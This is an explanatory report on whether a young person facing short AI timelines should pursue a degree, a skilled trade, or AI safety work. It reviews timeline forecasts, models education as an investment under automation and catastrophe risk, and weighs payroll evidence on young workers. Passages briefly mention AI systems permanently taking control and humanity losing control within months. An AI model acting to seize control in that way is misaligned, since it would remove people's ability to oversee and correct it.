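# Choosing between university, a skilled trade and AI safety work when transformative AI may be a few years away

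## The three options and the forecasts behind the choice

People who start a degree or an apprenticeship give up years, and often money, in return for better pay or better work later. Some young people deciding what to do after school now doubt that these benefits will come, because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most work or cause a catastrophe within a few years.

A 19-year-old first-year mathematics student in the European Union asked on the web forum LessWrong, *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* The student had read *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes people, and expected that by graduation in 2027 a machine would do a mathematician's "brain work" faster, better and more cheaply. The student planned to leave university, get a manual qualification and enjoy the next two or three years.

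Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would exceed that mark within a decade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date is hard to interpret without the definition used. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example because AI systems permanently take control.

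A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives, and a short timeline puts much of the probability within about five years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later, which readers could easily miss from the title. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but a student who plans only for that year ignores 80% of the probability. The median falls in 2029.

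### What each option takes

A bachelor's degree takes three years in most of Europe and four in the United States. Public universities in Germany charge little beyond a fee of a few hundred euros per semester, English universities charge nearly £10,000 a year, and many private American colleges list prices above $40,000. Even where tuition is free, students give up several years of full-time wages and earn only what they can from part-time work.

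Skilled trades, such as electrical work, plumbing and welding, are manual occupations that need vocational training. An apprenticeship usually lasts two to five years. The employer pays the apprentice from the start. The wage begins well below a qualified worker's (about half is common in the United States) and rises with each year of training. Some people take a vocational course first and pay for it themselves.

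AI safety work is paid work meant to reduce severe risks from AI, and it includes policy, operations and communications as well as research. It has no standard training. The quickest way in is an entry-level job or a fellowship, which is a funded, selective programme lasting weeks or months that trains newcomers and places them with mentors. Most beginners cannot count on getting either. In *Why AGI could be here soon*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours advises people starting their careers to try a round of applications, but expects that most will need to spend at least one to three years building skills first. They may do this in a salaried job or through a degree, so this option can cost anywhere from nothing to the full price of university.

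People can also combine the options. A student can read about AI safety in the evenings and apply for a summer fellowship, a graduate can start an apprenticeship at 22, and an electrician can donate to safety organisations. The forecast dates still matter because people can't get back the years they spend on one option.

### What forecasters expect, and of what

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds quantitative models of how quickly AI could take over AI research. It revises its dates several times a year. One revision was its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and on 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the dates forward sharply. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a much larger group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people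 in industry, together with "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record at predicting world events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of people who publish AI research. The website Metaculus pools the predictions of anyone who takes part. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave an estimate that The Decoder reported in May 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Estimate |
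|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
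| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI: AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
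| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people in every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047, if science continues undisrupted |

The recent November forecast is the one most likely to alarm a student. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive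 version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

They then tried several simple extrapolations. A straight line through the recent rate of progress put the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. When they extended staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, assuming exponential growth, they got mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 after they discarded every run that did not reach the 1.7 figure. These results are less independent than they look because most start from the METR report or other information about Anthropic. The group also warned that its hurried modelling might contain errors.

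The evidence for the fastest forecast comes mainly from Anthropic, while the best public objection to it relies mainly on data from other companies. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying competitors could use it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In the same month, its main rival, OpenAI, released fuller data on its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had released little of comparable quality.

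Some people who take the METR report seriously still expect later dates than AI Futures does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He criticised plans that need more time than that. He also criticised plans that assume the decisive events will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't, a criticism that fits the student on LessWrong fairly well.

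The expert panel seems to expect AGI much later. Its median date is 2050, but that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Under the same assumption, the panel gives a 25% chance by 2039, which becomes about 20%. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate questions. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival.

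There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the panel's later dates. The survey closed six months before the METR report. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but a model reached just over three hours while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more, and he counted himself among those who had been too cautious. Underestimating progress on benchmarks does not prove that the panel's AGI dates are too late, because its definition of AGI requires competence in every office occupation, but it is a reason to give earlier dates more weight.

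The Metaculus forecast falls between those of the groups, partly because it uses a different milestone. To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a long adversarial conversation test in which judges try to tell it from a person, pass knowledge exams, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system could do all of this and still be unable to run an office for a month.

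Forecasts sometimes move later as well as earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November, before this year's news led him to bring his dates forward again. Forecasts like his will change several times during a three-year degree. 80,000 Hours argues that computing power and the research workforce cannot keep growing at their present rate, and will probably hit limits around 2028–32. On that view, either AGI comes within about five years or progress slows considerably. A student therefore faces a high chance of early disruption, but could have many years of ordinary working life if AGI doesn't arrive in that period.

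### Capability, job loss and catastrophe have different dates

Every row of the table is about what AI can do. The student was worried about work and collapse, and neither would immediately follow from AI gaining those capabilities.

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people in every task by 2047, and that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, defined both in terms of machines doing the work better and more cheaply than people. The two dates should therefore be close, and some of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Even the later date is only for when such machines could be built. Before replacing a worker, a firm would still have to buy the system, reorganise around it, satisfy regulators and customers, and decide that it no longer needs the person. The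 forecasters whom Todd found to have underestimated progress in AI capabilities were mostly right to expect no large effect on employment by late 2026.

Catastrophe has a different timeline again. Zvi separates the time until an AI system has some capability from the time until it affects the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the time until everyone is dead. Humans could lose control before any wave of redundancies if AI systems inside a few companies became dangerous before ordinary firms had adopted them. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried about humanity losing control within 3 to 12 months. Mother Jones described timelines of months as outliers even among people who work on these risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

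Kokotajlo's forecasts show why these events need separate estimates. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* ("He risked everything to give a warning"), an October 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports a talk in which he put the chance of superintelligence, AI better than people at everything, at about 50% by 2029. He expected mass unemployment to begin between 2028 and 2030, and put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at about 70% if the world stays on its present course. The 70% figure has no date, so it does not mean a 70% chance of dying by 2029. Few other forecasters give a figure that high.

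### Three kinds of future

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. For someone choosing a career, whether people survive and how far automation reaches into ordinary jobs matter at least as much as the speed of progress, so it is more useful to sort the possibilities into fast automation that people survive, catastrophe, and slow or partial change.

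Under fast automation, AI takes over most work within roughly a decade, and people live on savings, state support or whatever work remains. A degree is a poor investment in this scenario, because the extra pay it brings may last only a few years, or end before graduation. An apprentice earns during training, and manual work may outlast office work if robots lag behind software. That advantage could be temporary. Kokotajlo, according to Sözcü, thinks no job is technically safe, and expects jobs to survive only where the law protects them, as with judges, or where people want a human, as in care. AI safety jobs also pay early, but if AI research is the first work that AI takes over, a junior research post may disappear sooner than a plumber's job.

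A catastrophe would make every qualification worthless. The better option for the person choosing would then be the one that gives them better years beforehand, which depends on temperament: some people love university, while the LessWrong student found the course hard and not very enjoyable. AI safety work is the only option that aims to make a catastrophe less likely, and it can do so only if the person can contribute before the outcome is settled.

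Slow or partial change covers everything from a stall in AI progress to decades of uneven automation across occupations. A degree has its best chance of paying off here, with some forty years to repay its cost, and dropping out without a good reason does the most damage. A trade can also provide a solid living, but someone who chose it over the academic career they wanted has given up a good deal because of a threat that never came. Someone who went straight into AI safety work depends on the field's continued funding, or on having skills that other employers want. 80,000 Hours thinks five years spent learning about AI would most likely not set anyone back. That is a judgement by an organisation that encourages people to enter the field. The organisation also tells everyone to keep a backup plan in case AGI comes late or not at all.

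### A good life and a safer world

A young person may want a good life for themselves and the people close to them, or to lower the risk from AI for everyone. Most want some of both, but two people with the same forecast can rank the options differently if they weigh these aims differently.

Suppose one person's career in AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one). Their own chance of survival rises by one in a million, which is about the risk of dying in a few hundred kilometres of driving and too small a benefit to choose a career for. Across eight billion people, the same reduction equals 8,000 lives saved in expectation. An altruist could accept years of low pay and insecurity for that, while someone who mainly wants a secure life could reasonably refuse, even if they both agree with every date in the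 table.

80,000 Hours writes for the first of these people. It says that helping with the arrival of AGI is probably the most impactful thing people can do if they are able to, but that not everyone should work on it. The LessWrong student asked about pay, travel, a partner and not wasting the next few years, so an answer has to begin with what those years of study or training would be worth to the student.

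## Calculating what years of study or training are worth

Economists treat a course of study or training as an investment, and they call the skills a person builds up this way human capital. According to *Course design in the age of AI* (2026), Theodore Schultz described education as an investment in 1960, and Gary Becker, Jacob Mincer and Yoram Ben-Porath developed formal theories of it over the following years.

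Suppose someone could earn €25,000 a year straight after school (an invented figure). A tuition-free four-year course costs them €100,000 in lost pay. If the course then raises their pay by 20%, they gain €5,000 a year and need 20 years of work to recover the lost pay. If AI eliminates the extra pay after ten years, they recover only half.

### The break-even premium

Let w be a year's pay without training, c the yearly fees, S the number of years of training, and p the earnings premium, meaning the extra yearly pay from training as a share of w. The student loses w + c in each of the S years of training and gains p × w in each year afterwards.

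Extra pay is worth less the later it comes. A euro received now can earn interest, which the yearly discount rate r accounts for. AI may also end the extra pay before it is due (with yearly probability h, the automation hazard), or a catastrophe may kill the student first (with yearly probability x). If these rates stay constant and the two events are independent, a euro due in t years is worth e^(−(r+h+x)t) euros today, where e is about 2.718. When the three rates add up to 13%, a euro due in ten years is worth 27 cents today.

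Writing k for r + h + x, and adding up the losses and gains over time, gives:

Cost of training = (w + c) × (1 − e^(−kS)) / k

Gain from training = p × w × e^(−kS) / k

Training breaks even when the two are equal. The k underneath cancels, and dividing both sides by w × e^(−kS) leaves:

p = (1 + c/w)(e^((r+h+x)S) − 1)

Training makes money only if the real premium is above this figure. The table applies the formula to a four-year course with a discount rate of 3% and no risk of catastrophe. Its figures, like those in this section's other worked examples, are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

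| Automation hazard | Required premium, no fees | With fees of 40% of untrained pay | With half pay during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 13% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% a year | 68% | 95% | 34% |
| 20% a year | 151% | 211% | 75% |

The fees column roughly fits a student at an English university who could otherwise earn £25,000. The last column, a crude stand-in for an apprenticeship, treats half pay as a negative fee, which halves the required premium. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) explains Becker's argument that trainees pay for general training (skills that any employer can use) by accepting a lower wage while they learn. The employer cannot recover the cost, because a trained worker can leave for a firm that pays the full market wage.

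With a 10% yearly automation hazard, the premium has about a one-in-three chance of disappearing before a four-year course ends. Adding a 5% yearly risk of death from catastrophe raises the premium required for that course from 68% to 105%. Without the catastrophe risk, a one-year course needs a premium of only 14% at the same automation hazard.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that everyone has the same income after automation, whether or not they trained. This limits the losses from training as well as the gains. If AI takes over most work in the third year of a course, the student loses three years of pay but no pay after that, because the job they turned down would have gone too.

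The calculation also assumes that a career never ends. This makes little difference when the hazard is high, because the premium would probably end before retirement anyway. With no hazard, limiting the career to 40 years after graduation raises the required premium from 13% to 18%.

The formula keeps pay without training flat, but real workers earn more as they gain experience. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) found signs that early experience is becoming more valuable in the occupations most exposed to AI. It used US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the most and least exposed quarters of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. For people three years into their careers, the return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points in the most exposed quarter relative to the least exposed (a log point is roughly 1%). A student who delays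 starting work gives up some of that experience, so studying costs a little more than the formula suggests.

The same study found that the return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points, from 7.5. Four years of schooling used to raise pay by about 35% within these occupations, and now raise it by about 32%. These figures exclude any gain from moving into a better-paid occupation through education. Even so, the premium has so far declined slowly, while h describes a sudden and total loss. The decline can still do serious damage if it speeds up. If the premium shrank by 10% every year from the start of a four-year course, it would have to begin at 82% for the course to break even, compared with 68% under a 10% hazard of sudden automation. The threshold is higher because pay in the job the student turned down would continue throughout.

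The p in the formula is the premium that training will bring in the future, but students can only observe what graduates earn today. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) cites an older finding that when people choose courses by current pay, each skill alternates between shortage and glut. The paper adds a version for AI, in which a planner who considers AI's immediate effect on productivity but ignores its later effect on wages trains people in the wrong skills.

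### Why a single hazard misleads

A constant hazard is convenient, but it poorly describes what most people with short timelines believe. They tend to think AI will either take over work soon or turn out to be much harder to develop than it looks. Under a constant 10% annual hazard, the chance of a premium lasting through a four-year course and a 40-year career is only about 1%.

Take a student who expects a free four-year course to raise their pay by 70%, with the same 3% discount rate, and who considers only two futures. In one, automation ends the premium three years from now, before they graduate. In the other, it never comes, and they work for 40 years after the course. Here are the results in years of untrained pay, at today's value:

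| Future | Pay given up | Extra pay gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation after three years | 2.9 | 0 | −2.9 |
| No automation | 3.8 | 14.5 | +10.7 |

Studying pays on average unless the first future has a probability above 10.7 / (10.7 + 2.9), or about 79%. If the premium lasted for three years after graduation instead, the threshold would be 84%.

With a single constant hazard, the same student would break even at about 10.3% a year, which implies only a 27% chance of automation within three years. So if a student puts the three-year risk at 50%, studying is worthwhile under the two-future calculation but not under the constant hazard. Both calculations use the same risk for the next three years, but their results differ because the constant hazard keeps eliminating premiums at the same rate for decades afterwards.

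The long future affects the result so much because four decades of higher pay are at stake if automation does not come, while a student can lose at most a few years of low pay if it comes early. In this example, each percentage point of probability on the long future counts nearly as much as four on the short one.

Suppose the hazard is 20% a year for five years and 2% a year after that, which roughly matches the argument from 80,000 Hours that AGI will either come by about 2032 or be delayed by slower progress. The chance of automation within five years is 63%, the same as with a constant 20% hazard, but the required premium is 39% instead of 151%.

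Economic models also use fixed dates. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) has a baseline scenario in which machines can do every task after 20 years and an aggressive one in which they can after five. A four-year course would need a premium of 33% to break even in the baseline scenario and 431% in the aggressive one. A 70% premium has to last almost seven years after graduation to break even, so the student's decision depends mainly on how likely they think automation is before then.

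### Deciding for the futures in which the choice matters

One reply to the student in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* reached much the same conclusion without arithmetic. The writer thought dropping out would be a proportionate response if civilisation were about to collapse in two or three years, but that even then the student wouldn't gain much from it. The writer suggested basing the decision on the plausible futures in which it mattered more, and looking for a more useful change to make for the other futures.

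To compare two options, a person multiplies the difference in how well they turn out in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adds up the results. A future where both turn out equally well adds nothing, however likely it is. For example, if AI makes everyone rich in 2029, or leaves everyone equally poor, a degree finished in 2031 makes no difference to life after that date.

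But the years before that date do differ, and readers will overlook this if they take "matters more" to mean "is the only one that matters". In the two-future example, the student who meets early automation loses almost three years of pay. That loss is small compared with the gain in the other future, but if early automation is likely enough, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

A dislike of studying makes the loss larger, and can be counted as an extra yearly fee equal to what the student would pay to avoid the course. The threshold falls from 79% to about 67% for someone who would give up half of their untrained pay to be somewhere else, and rises to about 90% for someone who would pay that much to be at university. The advice to stay was weaker for the LessWrong student, who was unhappy on the course and feared a collapse, than for most first-years, though by these figures,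 leaving is better only if the alternative is more enjoyable. Another commenter warned that a life chosen out of fear may be hard to enjoy.

The money calculation probably understates the harm of unhappy years of study if transformative AI arrives soon and is fatal, because those years would be all the life the student had left. The advice works best for someone who would be about equally happy studying or working, pays low fees, and thinks there is a substantial chance of slow change. It also applies only to a person's own prospects, because for someone who wants to lower the risk for others, the choice may matter most if transformative AI arrives soon.

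### Catastrophe, automation and savings

Automation and catastrophe enter the formula in the same way because each ends the advantage of having trained. Economists have long treated the risk of death this way. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) show that in standard models a risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience, because people who may not be alive later have less reason to save. The same reasoning applies to schooling.

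There is evidence that people invest less in education and training when they expect to die early. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had started with the same odds of developing Huntington's disease, an inherited neurological disorder that shortens life. Those who carried the mutation completed less education and job training, and a 1% shorter life expectancy was associated with roughly a 1% lower demand for college. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their 2012 working paper put the figure at 0.4% for finishing college. Chow and colleagues also describe a study from Malawi, where families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives.

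In Sri Lanka, far fewer women died in childbirth after 1946, which sharply raised girls' life expectancy. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found in *Life expectancy and human capital investments* that each extra year of expected life added 0.11 years of education. Studies of whole countries are less clear. *Longevity and Lifetime Education* reports that Acemoglu and Johnson found no significant effect of falling mortality on years of schooling in 47 economies. The Huntington's study is closest to the student's situation because it follows individuals who have reason to expect fewer years. But it can only show how people respond to such news, and some may regret how they responded.

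Extinction and automation have different consequences for what a person should do with money. Nobody would need money after extinction, but a 19-year-old who lives through automation may need an income for another 60 years and would have lost their main asset, the ability to earn money by working. Human capital made up 76% of the average American's total wealth in 1994, according to an estimate quoted in the textbook chapter *Investments in Human Capital*. The share must be higher for most school-leavers, who own very little else.

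When automation arrives, someone who started work at 18 could have three years of savings, while a student could have none, or a loan to repay. The formula counts the student's lost wages at their ordinary value, although money would be worth more than usual in a future where people can't earn it. If every euro were worth twice as much after early automation, the 79% threshold in the two-future example would fall to about 65%. If AI instead made everyone rich, a few thousand euros of savings would hardly matter and the threshold would rise.

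In January, Fortune (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that people will be able to have whatever they want, so savings will no longer determine how well they live. Advisor Perspectives (2026) replied that AI may disappoint, in which case markets would fall, governments would struggle with their debts and people would need savings. According to the article, nobody would need a pension if AI killed everyone, but that possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's plans. Savings insure against the futures Musk leaves out, so the reply is more convincing for anyone who isn't certain he is right.

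Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a future in which savings matter even more. AI replaces all human labour, and each household receives a share of the income from AI labour that depends on its wealth at that point. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. People therefore compete to save more beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Most of the effort is wasted because everyone else is saving more too. The model doesn't include education, but it suggests that studying has an extra cost, because students earn nothing in the years when saving is most valuable.

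A school-leaver could also buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if AI takes over a lot of work. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this and finds that it gives ordinary households only partial protection, because they can't buy the privately held part of the industry. Someone with a few thousand euros would in any case need enormous returns to replace a lifetime of wages.

These models also don't settle which discount rate to use. At a 10% interest rate, the four-year course in the first table would need a 49% premium even with no automation hazard. Chow and colleagues also expect rates to rise, because people save less when they expect to become rich or die soon. However, in a later paper by Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. A student can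 sensibly use an ordinary rate such as 3% and test a few others. Raising r out of fear of AI and also adding h and x would count the same danger twice.

Economists also disagree about whether everyone would have the same income after automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that wages will fall towards the cost of computing for any task whose results are easy to measure, whatever education the job used to require. Work with vague goals and results that take years to appear would hold its value for longer. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, thinks that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power (Fortune, April 2026). Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that people will keep doing tasks that depend on first-hand human experience, and that cheaper AI will raise the pay for those tasks. If so,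 some kinds of training could still raise earnings after AGI, which the formula rules out. None of these three sources shows that a typical degree would be one of those kinds.

Survivors would need more than income. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on people who live without a normal job, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners. Retirees are generally content if they chose to stop working, but people who lose their jobs suffer lasting harm to their health and life satisfaction, beyond what the lost income explains. Most lottery winners keep working. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash payments alone would fall well short. A person who has interests and friendships outside paid work may cope better with automation, and university is one of many places to find them.

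### What the formula leaves out

People who dislike risk will want a bigger premium than the break-even figure. In *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Palazzo (2026) models how this affects young people's choice between college subjects, apprenticeships and no training. They judge each path by its expected pay, minus a penalty for uncertainty, and by how much they would like or hate the training. In the model, fewer people choose paths with very uncertain prospects, even when demand for the work is likely to grow. Architecture, the most uncertain path, loses 4% of its share of workers, or about 7% if people are especially cautious.

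This flight also changes wages, which matters to anyone considering a trade because it looks safe. Crowding holds down wages in the safer paths, and shortages push them up elsewhere. After both effects, expected pay changes by no more than 6% in either direction on any path. One person who answered the LessWrong student had seen something similar in a country with high unemployment, where well-paying businesses and jobs soon filled up and customers put off home repairs.

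Palazzo's small estimates should not reassure anyone who expects transformative AI. He uses changes in official ten-year job projections, in which most work continues, to estimate the effect on demand, and he assumes an average penalty for uncertainty of 10% instead of measuring it. The model is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. It implies that a path everyone considers safe is worth less than it would be if nobody else had noticed it was safe.

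The formula also omits the option value of being able to leave a course early, because it treats the course as a single decision. Suppose the student in the two-future example will learn after one year which future they are in, and will leave if automation is coming. They then risk only one year of pay, so starting the course makes sense up to a 92% probability of early automation.

Working for a year before starting has option value as well. The delay costs the equivalent of only half a year's untrained pay if automation is not coming, and it spares the student a wasted year if it is. If the student had the same perfect information after 12 months, waiting would be better than starting at once whenever the probability of early automation is above about 34%. No real student will get such a clear answer, and forecasts that move back and forth every few months could keep a person waiting indefinitely.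 Waiting is most attractive when the university will hold the place and a decent job is available in the meantime.

Family support changes how much of this risk a student can bear. A student whose parents pay the rent and would take them back if things went wrong can afford to lose three years of wages. Someone who has to borrow, or whose family depends on their pay, may be unable to take the same risk even when the average result is good. If Maresca is right that income from AI will go to people who already own wealth, a student with rich parents also has much less to fear from graduating into a world without jobs.

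## Whether a university degree still pays

In 2024, full-time US workers with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $1,543 a week, 66% more than the $930 earned by those who had stopped after high school, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The unemployment rate was 2.5% for bachelor's graduates and 4.2% for those who had stopped after high school. In England, working-age graduates earned a median of £42,000 that year, 38% more than the £30,500 earned by non-graduates, according to the Department for Education. About 88% of the graduates had jobs, compared with 68% of the non-graduates.

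These gaps overstate how much a degree would raise a particular school-leaver's earnings. People who go to university tend to have better school results and richer parents, and many would have earned more than average without a degree. When the Institute for Fiscal Studies adjusted for such differences in 2020, it estimated that about one in five students in England would have been better off financially if they had not gone to university. Medicine and economics brought the largest gains, while creative arts brought almost none on average.

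Students must also graduate to earn the full premium, and only about six in ten who start college in the United States do so within six years. Those who leave without a degree earn about 10% more than people who never went. A new student with an average chance of graduating can therefore expect a premium of about 44%. In the earlier two-future example, studying would then stop paying at a 65% probability of early automation, rather than 79%. A student with good grades and enough money to stay enrolled is much more likely than average to graduate.

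Recent graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers overall, but by early 2025 their rate was higher. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put it at 5.8% for graduates aged 22 to 27, compared with about 4% for all workers. Unemployment was even higher among young workers as a whole, so a degree still helped people compete with others their age.

### What a degree supplies

Graduates earn more partly because of skills they learned on the course and partly because of signalling. The degree shows an employer that an applicant was able and persistent enough to finish, even if the job uses nothing from the course. In medicine, nursing and some other professions, a degree is a legal requirement. Students also meet people who may later hire them or tell them about vacancies.

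AI first threatens the skills that people can learn from a textbook. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) scores US occupations on their reliance on codified knowledge, which is written down and taught in standard form, and on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Since late 2022, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young people is no longer statistically significant after accounting for how many graduates each occupation employs, so it could reflect some other problem in the graduate job market. The result for older workers holds after the same adjustment.

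Universities mostly teach knowledge that can be written down, and graduates learn the rest through practice in their first jobs. If employers give the routine work of those jobs to AI, graduates may struggle to get the experience that employers still pay for.

A degree's value as a signal should decline more slowly. Employers learn less from grades when students can have AI write their coursework, but supervised exams still work, and admission to a selective university is still a signal because it comes before any coursework. Contacts are useful as long as they have jobs to offer. Legal requirements for a degree will probably last longest, because a government has to change them. They protect the profession better than individual applicants, since the law may let one doctor using AI see as many patients as three do now, so fewer doctors may be needed.

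### The gap in young people's employment

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing the number of entry-level jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for.

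Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

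Despite the 19% figure, young people's total employment in these firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. That decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, so it matters more to a student than to someone already employed. Base pay changed little, so graduates who found these jobs earned about what they would have expected, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

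The size of the gap depends on which other differences between occupations the researchers take into account. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth since November 2022 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 in two samples of firms.

| What the estimate takes into account | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
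|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the estimates by far the most, and none of the four estimates that include this adjustment is statistically significant at the 5% level. No occupation in the group least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, so the effect of AI exposure is hard to separate from other things that affect graduate jobs, such as the schooling that students missed during the pandemic. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, because graduates do the kind of work that AI is best at. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as two ends of a range.

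A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed occupations fell behind by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error. The comparable ADP figure was 13.2 points. In their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised population weights in the government survey. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, so it could miss graduates who went to start-ups.

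People who skip university may still face the same problem. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew overall but fell in the jobs most exposed to AI, and the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are highly exposed. The payroll data are at least as worrying for someone who goes straight from school into an office job as for a graduate.

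### Remote work as the alternative explanation

Junior workers' share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home explains the decline better than AI does. Junior employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, and remote work makes both harder. The paper cites research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18% more feedback on their code. If new recruits learn more slowly, employers have less reason to train them and more reason to hire experienced workers.

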